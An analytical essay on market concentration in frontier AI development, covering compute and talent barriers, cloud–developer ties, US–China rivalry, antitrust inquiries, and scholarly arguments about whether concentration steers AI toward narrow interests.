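A newcomer with enough money still has to find chips. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this would not meet demand. Memory is a particular constraint. It makes up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

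Large developers respond by reserving capacity years in advance. Forlini reports that Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity and facilities in the coming years total between $542 billion and $567 billion. That is about eight years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, although some of the contracts run for up to 20 years. A start-up could not sign such contracts. They are also dangerous for Anthropic because its customers can leave at any time, a point Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A fall in demand could therefore break up today's market structure quite suddenly.

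Skilled researchers are scarce too, and they prefer employers with plenty of compute. Newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire them from the leading developers. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs entering industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next generation. Experienced staff have also become more valuable as companies disclose less about their work. Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but by 2023 both Google and OpenAI were withholding the size and architecture of their best models.

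Data is a weaker barrier than it first appears. Companies with search engines, video sites and email services have material that others lack, and 79 per cent of US news sites in one survey had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. But developers can replace some of this material with synthetic data, though this takes more compute. User feedback also matters less than it does for a social network, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a friend joins. Conversations with users can improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider them the main source of gains. If each extra batch of data adds less than the last, a lagging firm can catch up.

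Customers' reluctance to switch is probably more important. A business that builds on one model writes instructions, tests and safety checks to suit it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites experiments in which rewording an instruction without changing its meaning altered which model ranked best. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more firms were using several models, but most still relied on one.

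Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though open models achieved roughly 90 per cent of the closed models' performance at a much lower price, according to research cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Switching models on OpenRouter is technically easy, so the difficulty of switching cannot fully explain that share. However, the rapid gains of Chinese models on the platform since then suggest that many customers do switch.

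The advantage a laboratory gains by using its private models to build the next ones could become the most important barrier to competitors. Korinek and Vipra argue that this advantage could keep growing as long as progress does not become harder too quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that this feedback loop is the core of the company's business plan and that the company will lose to rivals without it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's researchers have been roughly doubling their use of coding agents every month, measured at list prices, though this does not measure how much faster their research goes. If the loop works, imitation becomes less useful, since the leader may have moved on several versions by the time a copy is ready.

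### Ties between cloud companies and developers

Compute was scarce, so most independent developers made deals with companies that already had it. Microsoft put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. These deals made the market for models more competitive, because OpenAI and Anthropic could challenge Google without first building data centres. They also strengthened the cloud companies, which profit from their rivals' models as well as their own.

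The suppliers have a lot of leverage in such an arrangement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that they could put their own computing needs first, or use what they learn about the company's business to compete with it. Their leverage doesn't depend on votes. The holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares are mainly "strategic business partners", according to the filing.

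Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence by leasing data centres from other partners, at a rent of $125.2 billion over five years. But Forlini lists its largest infrastructure partners in 2026 as Broadcom, Google and Amazon, with potential financing of $42 billion, $20 billion and $15 billion respectively. Even a developer of Anthropic's size therefore relies on competitors in its effort to depend on them less.

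OpenAI has had more success in diversifying its suppliers. Its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft has ended, and it now rents computing power from at least five companies. A company that makes both chips and models can benefit without abusing its power, because it avoids paying another firm's profit margin. But it could harm competition by refusing to sell those chips to others or by offering them on worse terms.

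### Why the United States and China lead

Fixed costs can explain why there are few frontier developers, but not why nearly all of them are in two countries. One reason is that talent and capital attract each other. Researchers move to places with well-funded laboratories, investors look for companies near experienced researchers, and former employees start new firms nearby. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, for example. A country that starts late has to attract people and money at the same time.

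Energy also favours large countries. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of demand equals about 25 per cent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of the United Kingdom's. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so 30 gigawatts would cost more than $1.1 trillion. Power supply limits how much of the industry smaller countries can hold, but they can still host a few very large sites or a frontier laboratory that rents compute abroad.

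The factories and equipment makers in the chip supply chain are mostly in East Asia and Europe, but American firms design most of the chips and buy a large share of them. The US government can use this position against rivals. Since October 2022, it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, although it has changed the limits several times.

The controls have raised China's costs, but China is still competing. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that constructing a 400-megawatt data centre costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. But Chinese operators have had to use less efficient chips, and cheaper construction offsets little of that disadvantage because servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of a large American AI data centre. The controls also give Chinese developers a stronger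 reason to use their chips efficiently and give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market.

China's government has added to that incentive with an industrial policy that combines a state-backed chip fund of $47.5 billion with support for new factories, domestic chip design, and the equipment and materials that chipmakers need. Korinek and Vipra found that by late 2024 China had made significant progress but still depended on foreign technology. Together, the controls and subsidies have probably made China a more separate centre of AI development. They have done little for third countries, which may now face limits on both the chips they can buy and the models they can use.

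### How well the opposing forces work

Open-weight release removes much of the development cost for everyone except the original developer. A start-up can adapt a free model for its own customers and compete on service. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number at what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, meaning the best performance available at a given price, rose from two to eight in three years, and firms rarely stayed there for more than a few months. Because a cheap, mediocre model can be on this frontier, the count is good evidence of competition for customers but weaker evidence of competition to build the most capable model.

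Distillation, training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs, can work even when the stronger model is closed. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign, a scale that suggests the method is valuable. But distillation depends on access to the stronger model, which the leader can restrict by blocking accounts or keeping its best system private. Distillation therefore narrows the gap after a release but gives the follower no obvious way to take the lead.

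Falling hardware prices have less effect on concentration than one might expect. If cheaper chips halve both F and c in the example, the large firm's average cost falls from $2 to $1 and the small firm's from $11 to $5.50, which is still five and a half times as much. In practice, the leaders spend their savings on larger training runs.

Alternative chips could do more to spread frontier development, because they weaken Nvidia's hold on supply. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using software that assigns each job to suitable hardware. It says the software took years of significant investment, so large companies can choose among chipmakers more freely than small ones.

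A newcomer with enough money can still reach the frontier. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model Grok-2 had placed it third among laboratories on a widely used ranking. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. Few can afford this, however, and Musk already owned a social network that gave xAI both data and users. His example shows that incumbents are vulnerable mostly to other very rich companies and individuals.

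### Antitrust inquiries

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Microsoft's cloud partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned that firms that control critical inputs might restrict access to them, and that partnerships could extend existing market power. In July 2024, American, British and EU competition authorities raised similar concerns in a joint statement.

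The inquiries produced information but little change. A Federal Trade Commission staff report in January 2025 warned that the partnerships could limit rivals' access to computing power and talent, but imposed no remedies. The CMA closed its reviews of the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships without a full investigation. It decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The European Commission had concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's investment was not a merger under EU rules.

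Part of the difficulty is legal, because merger law focuses on changes of control, and a cloud company can gain leverage without one through a supply contract and non-voting shares. Companies can also obtain a start-up's main assets without buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the start-up $650 million in a licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra report that scrutiny had made large technology companies wary of ordinary acquisitions, so the scrutiny may have changed the form of such deals more than their number.

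Among other remedies, common technical standards would make it easier to switch models and seem fairly harmless. Forcing companies to share data could conflict with privacy law, and forcing them to publish research could spread dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 the OECD was still urging governments to monitor partnerships and acquisitions closely, and warned that acting late might let concentration become entrenched.

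### Public compute and national AI programmes

Governments can also try to add competitors or give researchers an alternative to private clouds, but even their large programs are small compared with the industry's spending. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 allocated more than $50 billion to domestic chip research and manufacturing, and the European Chips Act of 2023 allocated €43 billion. The five largest US technology firms expected to invest $660 billion in 2026, or roughly the European sum every month.

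Public computing for AI is smaller still. According to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, private companies own most of the 500 large AI computing systems that Epoch AI studied. The UK's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, which provide about 0.3 per cent as much compute as OpenAI used in December 2025. A machine of this size is useful for university research, including work that companies have no commercial reason to do, but it cannot train a frontier model on a competitive schedule.

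National models have similar limits. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on a public supercomputer. A hospital or ministry can run it without a foreign company's permission, but it was well behind the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections that each frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. It notes that a government trying to catch up would have to keep reinvesting on a growing scale and acquire know-how that "money alone does not buy".

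A country may not need to reach the frontier if its aim is to use AI well. The OECD expects countries without leading developers to gain productivity from foreign models, although they will receive only a small part of the profits. They will also be exposed to price rises, export controls and decisions to give the best models only to selected customers. A national programme that runs a good open model domestically can reduce that exposure for ordinary work. It offers much less protection where the newest capabilities matter, as in cyber defence, since an attacker may have a stronger model.

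## The arguments that concentration serves narrow interests

Much of what critics blame on concentrated control of AI would also happen in a competitive industry, because it comes from the profit motive. Concentration has a separate effect mainly when customers and governments have no other supplier, or when a few companies determine which ideas anyone tries.

### One firm or five

Suppose an AI developer can afford only one of two projects. Project A, a program that replaces call-centre staff, returns 10 to the firm and 4 to the rest of society. Project B, a program that helps nurses spot complications early, returns 6 to the firm and 12 to the rest of society. Project B is worth more in total, 18 against 14, but the firm picks Project A because it would earn 10 instead of 6.

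If five competing firms, each with its own customers, faced the same prices, they would all compare 10 with 6 and pick A. Breaking up the monopoly would therefore not change the direction of development. A subsidy of 5 for project B would change it, whether there was one firm or five.

This result assumes that one firm's choice of project doesn't reduce what the others earn. Suppose instead that 10 and 6 are fixed prizes, which all the firms working on a project share equally. If all five chose A, each would earn 2, and any of them could earn 6 by switching to B. They settle with three firms on A, earning 3.3 each, and two on B, earning 3 each. Competition has produced project B, which the single firm would have ignored. A Mises Institute commentary makes the general point that competition changes how many technological experiments an economy runs.

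Crowding can also make competition worse than monopoly. Suppose two firms can each pursue a line of research worth 10 or another worth 4, and keep all of the value. The first firm pursues the line worth 10. The second would earn 4 from the other line but can expect 5 by racing the first, so it joins the race. Society gets 10 instead of the 14 it would have gotten if a single owner of both laboratories had pursued both lines. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Squintani and Hopenhayn, 2016) finds this bias toward high-return areas even when profits equal social value, and attributes it to entry, since each newcomer lowers the expected reward of everyone already working on the same line.

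Races also favour quick results. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) shows in a model that firms rush toward discoveries that are easy but less valuable, and toward inventions whose value they can keep. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) estimates that if a planner had allocated Covid-19 drug research to benefit society most, 74 per cent more firms would have worked on vaccines and 17 per cent more on novel compounds. Drug research differs from AI research, but a developer that expects a rival's release next month has a similar reason to choose the quick project. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a compatible result for research that uses AI, with simulated firms attempting more radical work when their monopolies last longer.

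Concentration can also make the public worse off without changing what anyone builds. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares a monopoly supplier of AI with a competitive market. In its model, workers whom AI can replace earn more before tax under monopoly, presumably because expensive AI replaces fewer of them. But competition raises output so much that, if the government redistributes some of the gains, every worker ends up better off than under monopoly. The model leaves open whether a monopolist's profits would speed up AI development.

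A government can tax those profits for the public's benefit. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) finds that concentration makes it easier to fund payments to the public, and that most of this effect disappears once the first few rivals enter. Its benchmark measures market power as 1/m for m equal firms, so going from one firm to two cuts market power from 1 to 0.5, while going from ten to twenty-five cuts it only from 0.1 to 0.04. But concentration also gives firms more bargaining power, and a government that depends on them may find their profits hard to tax.

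### Acemoglu on automation

The economist Daron Acemoglu has given the fullest account of why developers would choose projects like A. He works with a theory called directed technological change, in which economic incentives determine what kinds of technology people invent as well as how much they invent. His argument about AI runs as follows:

1. AI can develop in more than one direction, and developers choose between them.
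2. Developers choose the direction that pays them best.
3. Automation is more profitable than its value to society justifies, while tools that make workers' skills more valuable are less profitable than theirs does.
4. Developers therefore build too much automation and too few aids to workers.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) supports it partly with a gap between wages and the social cost of labour. Suppose an employee costs a company $30 an hour but could produce only $20 an hour in the next best job. A machine that does the work for $25 an hour saves the company $5 an hour, but society spends $25 to free up labour worth $20. Taxes can widen the gap. Acemoglu's *Written Testimony* (2023) to a US Senate committee put the tax burden on labour at 25 to 30 per cent and the burden on equipment and computers at about 5 per cent.

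High markups, meaning prices far above the cost of production, distort research in a similar way. Acemoglu's example is medicine, where treatments for late-stage disease appear to have higher markups than prevention. In 2011 a drug company charged $120,000 for four doses of a melanoma drug that extends life by about four months.

Once research has gone in one direction, it tends to continue. In Acemoglu's model, S scientists working in a field produce new technology in proportion to:

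S<sup>1/(1 − δ)</sup>

The number δ, which is at least 0 and below 1, measures how much researchers in a field benefit from each other's work. If δ is 0, twice as many scientists produce twice as much. If δ is 0.5, output grows with the square of the number of scientists, so twice as many produce four times as much. A field with an early lead therefore rewards newcomers better and keeps attracting them, even if another field would serve society better in the long run.

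In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first directs untrained people through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for mechanics' expertise. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few experts. They consider only tools like the third, which create new kinds of skilled work, unambiguously good for workers. Such work adds up over time, and in 2018 more than six in ten American workers had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

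A serious objection is that employers, not the developers of general-purpose models, decide whether the same model replaces a translator or helps one work faster. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation also makes goods cheaper, but reply that developers' goals still shape the tools. OpenAI, for example, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that measures progress by that standard will work hardest on replacing people.

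Acemoglu and colleagues also expect AI to be more useful as an assistant than as a replacement, because an expert can catch an assistant's mistakes, while an automated system has to be nearly flawless. This reply weakens as AI systems become more reliable. If machines can do a job well without supervision, employers have less reason to buy tools for the people who do it now.

Acemoglu mostly explains why all five firms in the example would pick A, and says less about concentration. In his testimony, he partly blamed competitive pressure for employers' focus on cutting costs, and said that a market of many small AI providers would not be a panacea. He expected an oligopoly to increase inequality, because a few companies would take most of the profits, but said only that it "could" give them more influence over the direction of technology.

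### AI Now on corporate power

The AI Now Institute gives concentration a much larger role. It starts with the discovery, around 2012, that existing algorithms improved greatly with more data and computing power. A few technology companies controlled those resources, employed many of the people who could use them and owned the products that could earn money from a model. They therefore had good reason to favour research that depended on scale, and because their laboratories dominated leading conferences, that preference spread through the field. AI Now concludes that the "bigger-is-better" approach serves these companies' interests and isn't simply the natural course of the science.

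But AI developers may have chosen scale because it worked, in which case a university or ministry with the same budget would probably have made the same choice. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives some support to this view. It describes the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. It also notes that AI researchers have always crowded around popular ideas, and that they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades, so a field can evidently be narrow without a few companies controlling it.

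In AI Now's defense, the success of scale does not show that cheaper methods would have failed, since nobody funded them as generously. But without that comparison, AI Now's claim is also hard to confirm.

AI Now makes a stronger argument about who uses AI on whom. Its examples include hiring, criminal justice and immigration enforcement, where an employer or agency buys the system and the people being assessed often cannot refuse it or challenge its mistakes. Because the buyer can be satisfied even when those people are worse off, the seller has little commercial reason to fix the problem. The argument supports the claim that AI can serve narrow interests, but it applies equally to small vendors of such systems.

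The institute itself calls the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". In 2025 it wrote that no profit-making uses of AI existed or were on the horizon. Anthropic's revenue growth since then makes it hard to defend the claim that none were on the horizon, although revenue is not profit. The institute also argued that cloud companies can benefit from the data-centre boom even if the developers who rent from them fail, and that argument has held up better.

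### Carvalho on elites that no longer need workers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores a more extreme possibility that he calls a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome. He makes two arguments that are easy to confuse, and only one depends on market concentration.

One argument rests on the premise that advanced AI will keep requiring huge investments and secret know-how. On this account, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals will exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them and protect their secrets. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies can buy their suppliers and customers until much of the economy belongs to what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole". They can turn this wealth into political power through lobbying, bargaining over taxes and threats to cut off access.

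They can also exploit customers who have come to depend on them, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a company replaces staff who cost $100 million a year with an AI service that costs $40 million. A year later, going back would cost $130 million because the company would have to recruit and train everyone again. A sole supplier can then raise its price to almost $130 million, leaving the customer worse off than before it adopted AI. Unlike in the two-project example, having several firms changes the outcome. If a rival offers an equally good service for $45 million and switching is easy, the supplier can't charge much more than that.

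Carvalho himself raises the best objection, which is that the leading companies will lose most of their hold over everyone else if powerful AI becomes cheap to develop. He thought the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 had made this more likely. He replies that profits could move to companies that sell applications, as they moved from the makers of internet equipment to Google, Facebook and Amazon after the 1990s. Governments might also restrict powerful models for security reasons, which would protect the leaders from competition. The evidence since then supports both sides, because open-weight models have stayed a few months behind while the cost of building frontier models has kept rising.

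Carvalho also argues that AI could deprive democratic and egalitarian institutions of the support they need. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, elites accepted wider voting rights, public schools and welfare partly because they needed workers and feared revolt. If AI and robots can do the work, elites no longer need workers, and if AI also helps to suppress or distract protesters, they no longer need to fear revolt. A rich family might convert its car factory to make household robots and live on what the robots produce. It would need few employees or customers, and would make few transactions for the state to tax.

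This argument holds only if machines replace nearly all human labour, including physical work, and their owners overcome voters, courts and armies before any of them intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise about labour and expect people to spend more of their working time specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Carvalho can reply that even a small chance of such a disaster justifies precautions. That is a good reason to study the risk, but his essay gives no way to estimate how large it is.

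It also provides little support for the first link. Carvalho rightly says that this danger does not depend on how concentrated the AI market is. If a thousand competing firms sold cheap robots, elites would stop needing workers just as quickly, or perhaps sooner.

### Kilian on feedback loops

In Carvalho's account, governments and AI companies strengthen each other. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, generalises this idea as structural risk, which comes from the way AI and its social setting change each other, even without a malfunction or an attacker. Existing conditions can make AI dangerous, as when commercial pressure leads a company to release an untested model, and AI can also change the conditions, as when recommendation algorithms increase political polarisation. The most serious cases are feedback loops, in which each change intensifies the next.

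One loop directly affects concentration. Companies release models faster because they fear their rivals. Governments that fear falling behind other countries then invest more in AI and adopt it sooner. In their hurry, they have to choose among the leading companies' existing products, and their spending strengthens those companies even if nobody planned this. Governments end up depending on a small group of suppliers, which Kilian describes as a subtle form of state capture.

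A government could drop a supplier that ignored its rules if it had twenty interchangeable ones, but not easily if its intelligence agencies relied on a single model.

The framework's weakness is that it can fit almost any sequence of events, because many feedback loops also run in the other direction. High profits attract competitors, and scandals lead to regulation. Whether a loop grows depends on its strength. Suppose an extra $1 billion of government spending on AI causes another $500 million, then $250 million, and so on. The total approaches $2 billion. If each round were instead 20 per cent larger than the last, spending would keep growing until something else stopped it. Kilian identifies a plausible mechanism but does not measure its strength, though the simulations and structural risk index Kilian proposes might help to do so.

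In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) applies similar reasoning to several harms, arguing that lower wages, disinformation and concentrated wealth could together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately focuses on cases where AI's harms outweigh its benefits. His scenario assumes that power remains spread among many governments and companies, so it does not require a single dominant developer.

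### When governments set the priorities

If two governments directed AI development instead of a few companies, profit would matter less, but the public would not necessarily benefit. A government that cared about everyone's welfare would pick project B in the original example, because B is worth 18 in total and A only 14. Rivalry can change that choice. Suppose A also has military uses, and if one government picks A while its rival picks B, the first gains 10 in security and the rival loses 10. The table shows the value to the first government, then the value to the second.

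| | Second government picks A | Second government picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **First government picks A** | 14, 14 | 24, 8 |
| **First government picks B** | 8, 24 | 18, 18 |

Each government does better by picking A, whatever its rival does. Both therefore end up with 14, although both could have had 18. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The governments could escape it by agreeing to pick B, but only if each could check that the other was complying.

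Real governments also have narrow interests. In his testimony, Acemoglu said that Chinese AI development focuses much more on surveillance because the Communist Party wants to control people's political beliefs and activities. American voters can remove their government, but they can't easily judge programmes they know little about. Kilian points out that journalists and watchdogs often lack the access or expertise to examine AI used in defence.

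State direction may also lead people to try fewer ideas. Carvalho expects the US government to back the companies most likely to reach human-level AI first, even when other companies have more widely useful products. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* reviews evidence that suggests this is a poor way to support research. Top-down incentives distorted the direction of academic research in China, and open-ended US defence funding led to more successful innovations than traditional contracts. Support for broad sectors, such as heavy industry in South Korea, did better. Acemoglu therefore wants governments to correct misleading prices and leave the experiments to firms and scientists.

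People outside the United States and China have the least say over frontier AI, because they can't vote in American elections or influence the Chinese leadership. Carvalho warns that the United States could gain great leverage over its allies by controlling their supply of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about competition between governments. They argue that a country that rushes unsafe AI into hospitals or power grids mostly harms its own people, so it has little reason to race. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable for civilian AI, but they explicitly exclude military AI, where governments have the strongest incentive to race.

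### The case for having only a few developers

A small number of developers may be easier to regulate, because inspectors can visit five companies more often than five hundred and a government can more easily notice if one of them breaks the rules. But five companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily, so the advantage depends on how independent the regulator is.

Concentration might also reduce the pressure on developers to race. Carvalho, who favours stronger competition policy, accepts that competition could push AI companies to take greater risks and neglect safety. A company with a secure lead can delay a release for more testing without losing its customers. But this pressure depends more on how secure the lead is than on how many companies there are. OpenAI and Anthropic are far ahead of other AI start-ups but close to each other, so each still has a strong reason to hurry.

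The most persuasive argument for concentration is that releasing a model's weights gives its dangerous abilities to criminals and hostile states at the same time as everyone else. Kilian cites research showing that simple retraining can remove all of an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model if a serious danger emerges later. He also describes how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery AI system and generated thousands of potential chemical weapons in under six hours. Kilian sees openness as a matter of degree and supports limits mainly for the most capable general-purpose models.

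Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already too widespread to contain. They would rather strengthen the defences that an attacker has to get past, such as email filters, software security and controls on dangerous biological materials. Restricting AI to a few companies also creates weaknesses. If thousands of products rely on the same model, one flaw affects them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research requires.

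Both positions have merit, because the value of restricting access to models depends on how long the restriction lasts. In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly half a year. Keeping the best models closed therefore gives defenders enough time to fix known flaws, but not enough to rebuild old systems.

Customers can also discipline developers by refusing to buy products that harm them, though this works best for harms they notice and suffer themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader, while Cruise took more risks and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. However, this is a small sample, and Cruise's troubles owed a lot to regulators, who revoked its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss social media, where companies faced few consequences for harms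 such as teenage depression and political polarisation, because these are much harder to trace to a particular algorithm than a crash is to a particular car.

### Whether society has time to steer

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for optimism is that powerful technologies usually spread slowly. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that, like electricity, it may transform the economy, but over decades. Companies have to turn new methods into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. American factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

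Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One widely sold AI tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that comes too late to warn the doctor. If such problems keep slowing adoption, governments will have time to notice harms and respond before any company gains overwhelming power.

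Growth since then has been faster than this account might suggest. Anthropic, for example, now earns far more in a quarter than it expected to earn in all of 2025. This growth suggests that governments have less time than the history of electricity implies, but it does not refute the argument, because spending can rise long before companies reorganise their work.

Concentration could still be harmful if AI spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentrated power among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology, and they recommend more competition and more open models. Their argument for slow diffusion depends on many organisations having to change how they work. But a laboratory that uses its own models to build better ones needs to change only itself, so it could extend its lead while the rest of the economy was still adapting.

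## Whose interests AI development has followed in practice

AI companies have often done what suits their owners, but there is seldom evidence that concentration is the reason. Profit, the cost of research and a shortage of data explain many of these choices. Concentration matters most for access, because a few companies can now decide who uses the most capable models.

### Researchers and models move to companies

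Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Universities built one on their own and five jointly with companies. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. The list favours companies, though, because models are included partly for setting records, and few universities can afford a record-setting training run. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google has spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory alone, as much as the US government allocated to non-defence academic research into AI.

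AI researchers have also moved into industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. Industry employed 48 per cent of them in 2001 and 68 per cent in 2019. Those who left a university for good published 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average and obtained 530 per cent more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few academics patent anything. The move raised a researcher's chance of patenting by only six percentage points.

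Pay is the obvious rival explanation. Between 2001 and 2021, earnings for the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in constant dollars, while those of their academic counterparts rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Concentration probably contributed, since the academics who left went increasingly to large, old firms that can afford such salaries. But a single dominant employer would have little reason to pay so much, so several rich companies are probably bidding for the same people.

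Researchers who want to patent may also be the ones who choose to leave academia. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, dealt with a similar problem by comparing authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. Companies therefore recruit people who have just proved themselves in public, but the comparison doesn't show what companies then ask them to work on. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that the published work of those who move tends to become less novel and less influential. Companies may be assigning them duller projects or keeping the best results secret.

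### What companies choose to study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the topics of 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses of AI. About 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers dealt with such uses.

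That gap is small, but it hides larger differences between topics. The table converts the counts into papers per 1,000.

| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |

Relative to their output, the companies published twice as much as the universities on errors that annoy paying customers, and about a third as much on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This is what one would expect if profit guided research. The medical gap is weaker evidence, because several of the universities have medical schools. Neither group studied persuasion much, although the companies themselves acknowledge it as a risk.

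Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but also a belief among researchers that the gravest danger comes from future autonomous AI. That belief leads companies to focus on testing models before release rather than studying how released models affect people. It may be mistaken, but it doesn't obviously benefit shareholders. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, 16 per cent compared with 12. A search of published abstracts misses whatever companies study in private.

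Outside researchers can't easily fill the gaps, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. When a handful of companies serve most users, a few refusals to share those records can keep most of the evidence from researchers.

Direct funding gives companies limited control over academic research. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that large technology companies funded 10 per cent of the papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent. But about 12 per cent of the company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. The funding data come from acknowledgements, which omit much of the support companies give, and they end too early to show much effect from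 the release of ChatGPT. The difference in citations may also arise because companies fund the most promising work.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews evidence from several studies that AI research, especially in industry, has narrowed to fewer tasks and methods. Companies could have caused this by rewarding work that suited their products, or researchers might equally have converged on the methods that worked best.

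### Which languages models serve

If a company pursues profit, its models should work best in the languages of rich customers. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) used a more demanding test of this than most in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They had each model translate 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. Another AI model then compared the result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A translation passed if it scored at least 80.

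Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the test, passed 97 per cent of the time on chains of widely used languages, such as Romanian, Hungarian, German and Polish. It passed 59 per cent of the time on two chains that included languages with little written material online, such as Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani. The next-best model passed 32 per cent of the time on those chains.

Errors accumulate over each chain, so the failures look worse than a user would find them. Each text goes through five translations. If every step independently preserved the meaning 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain would preserve it only 59 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). A single translation that failed one time in ten would still be far too unreliable for a medical leaflet.

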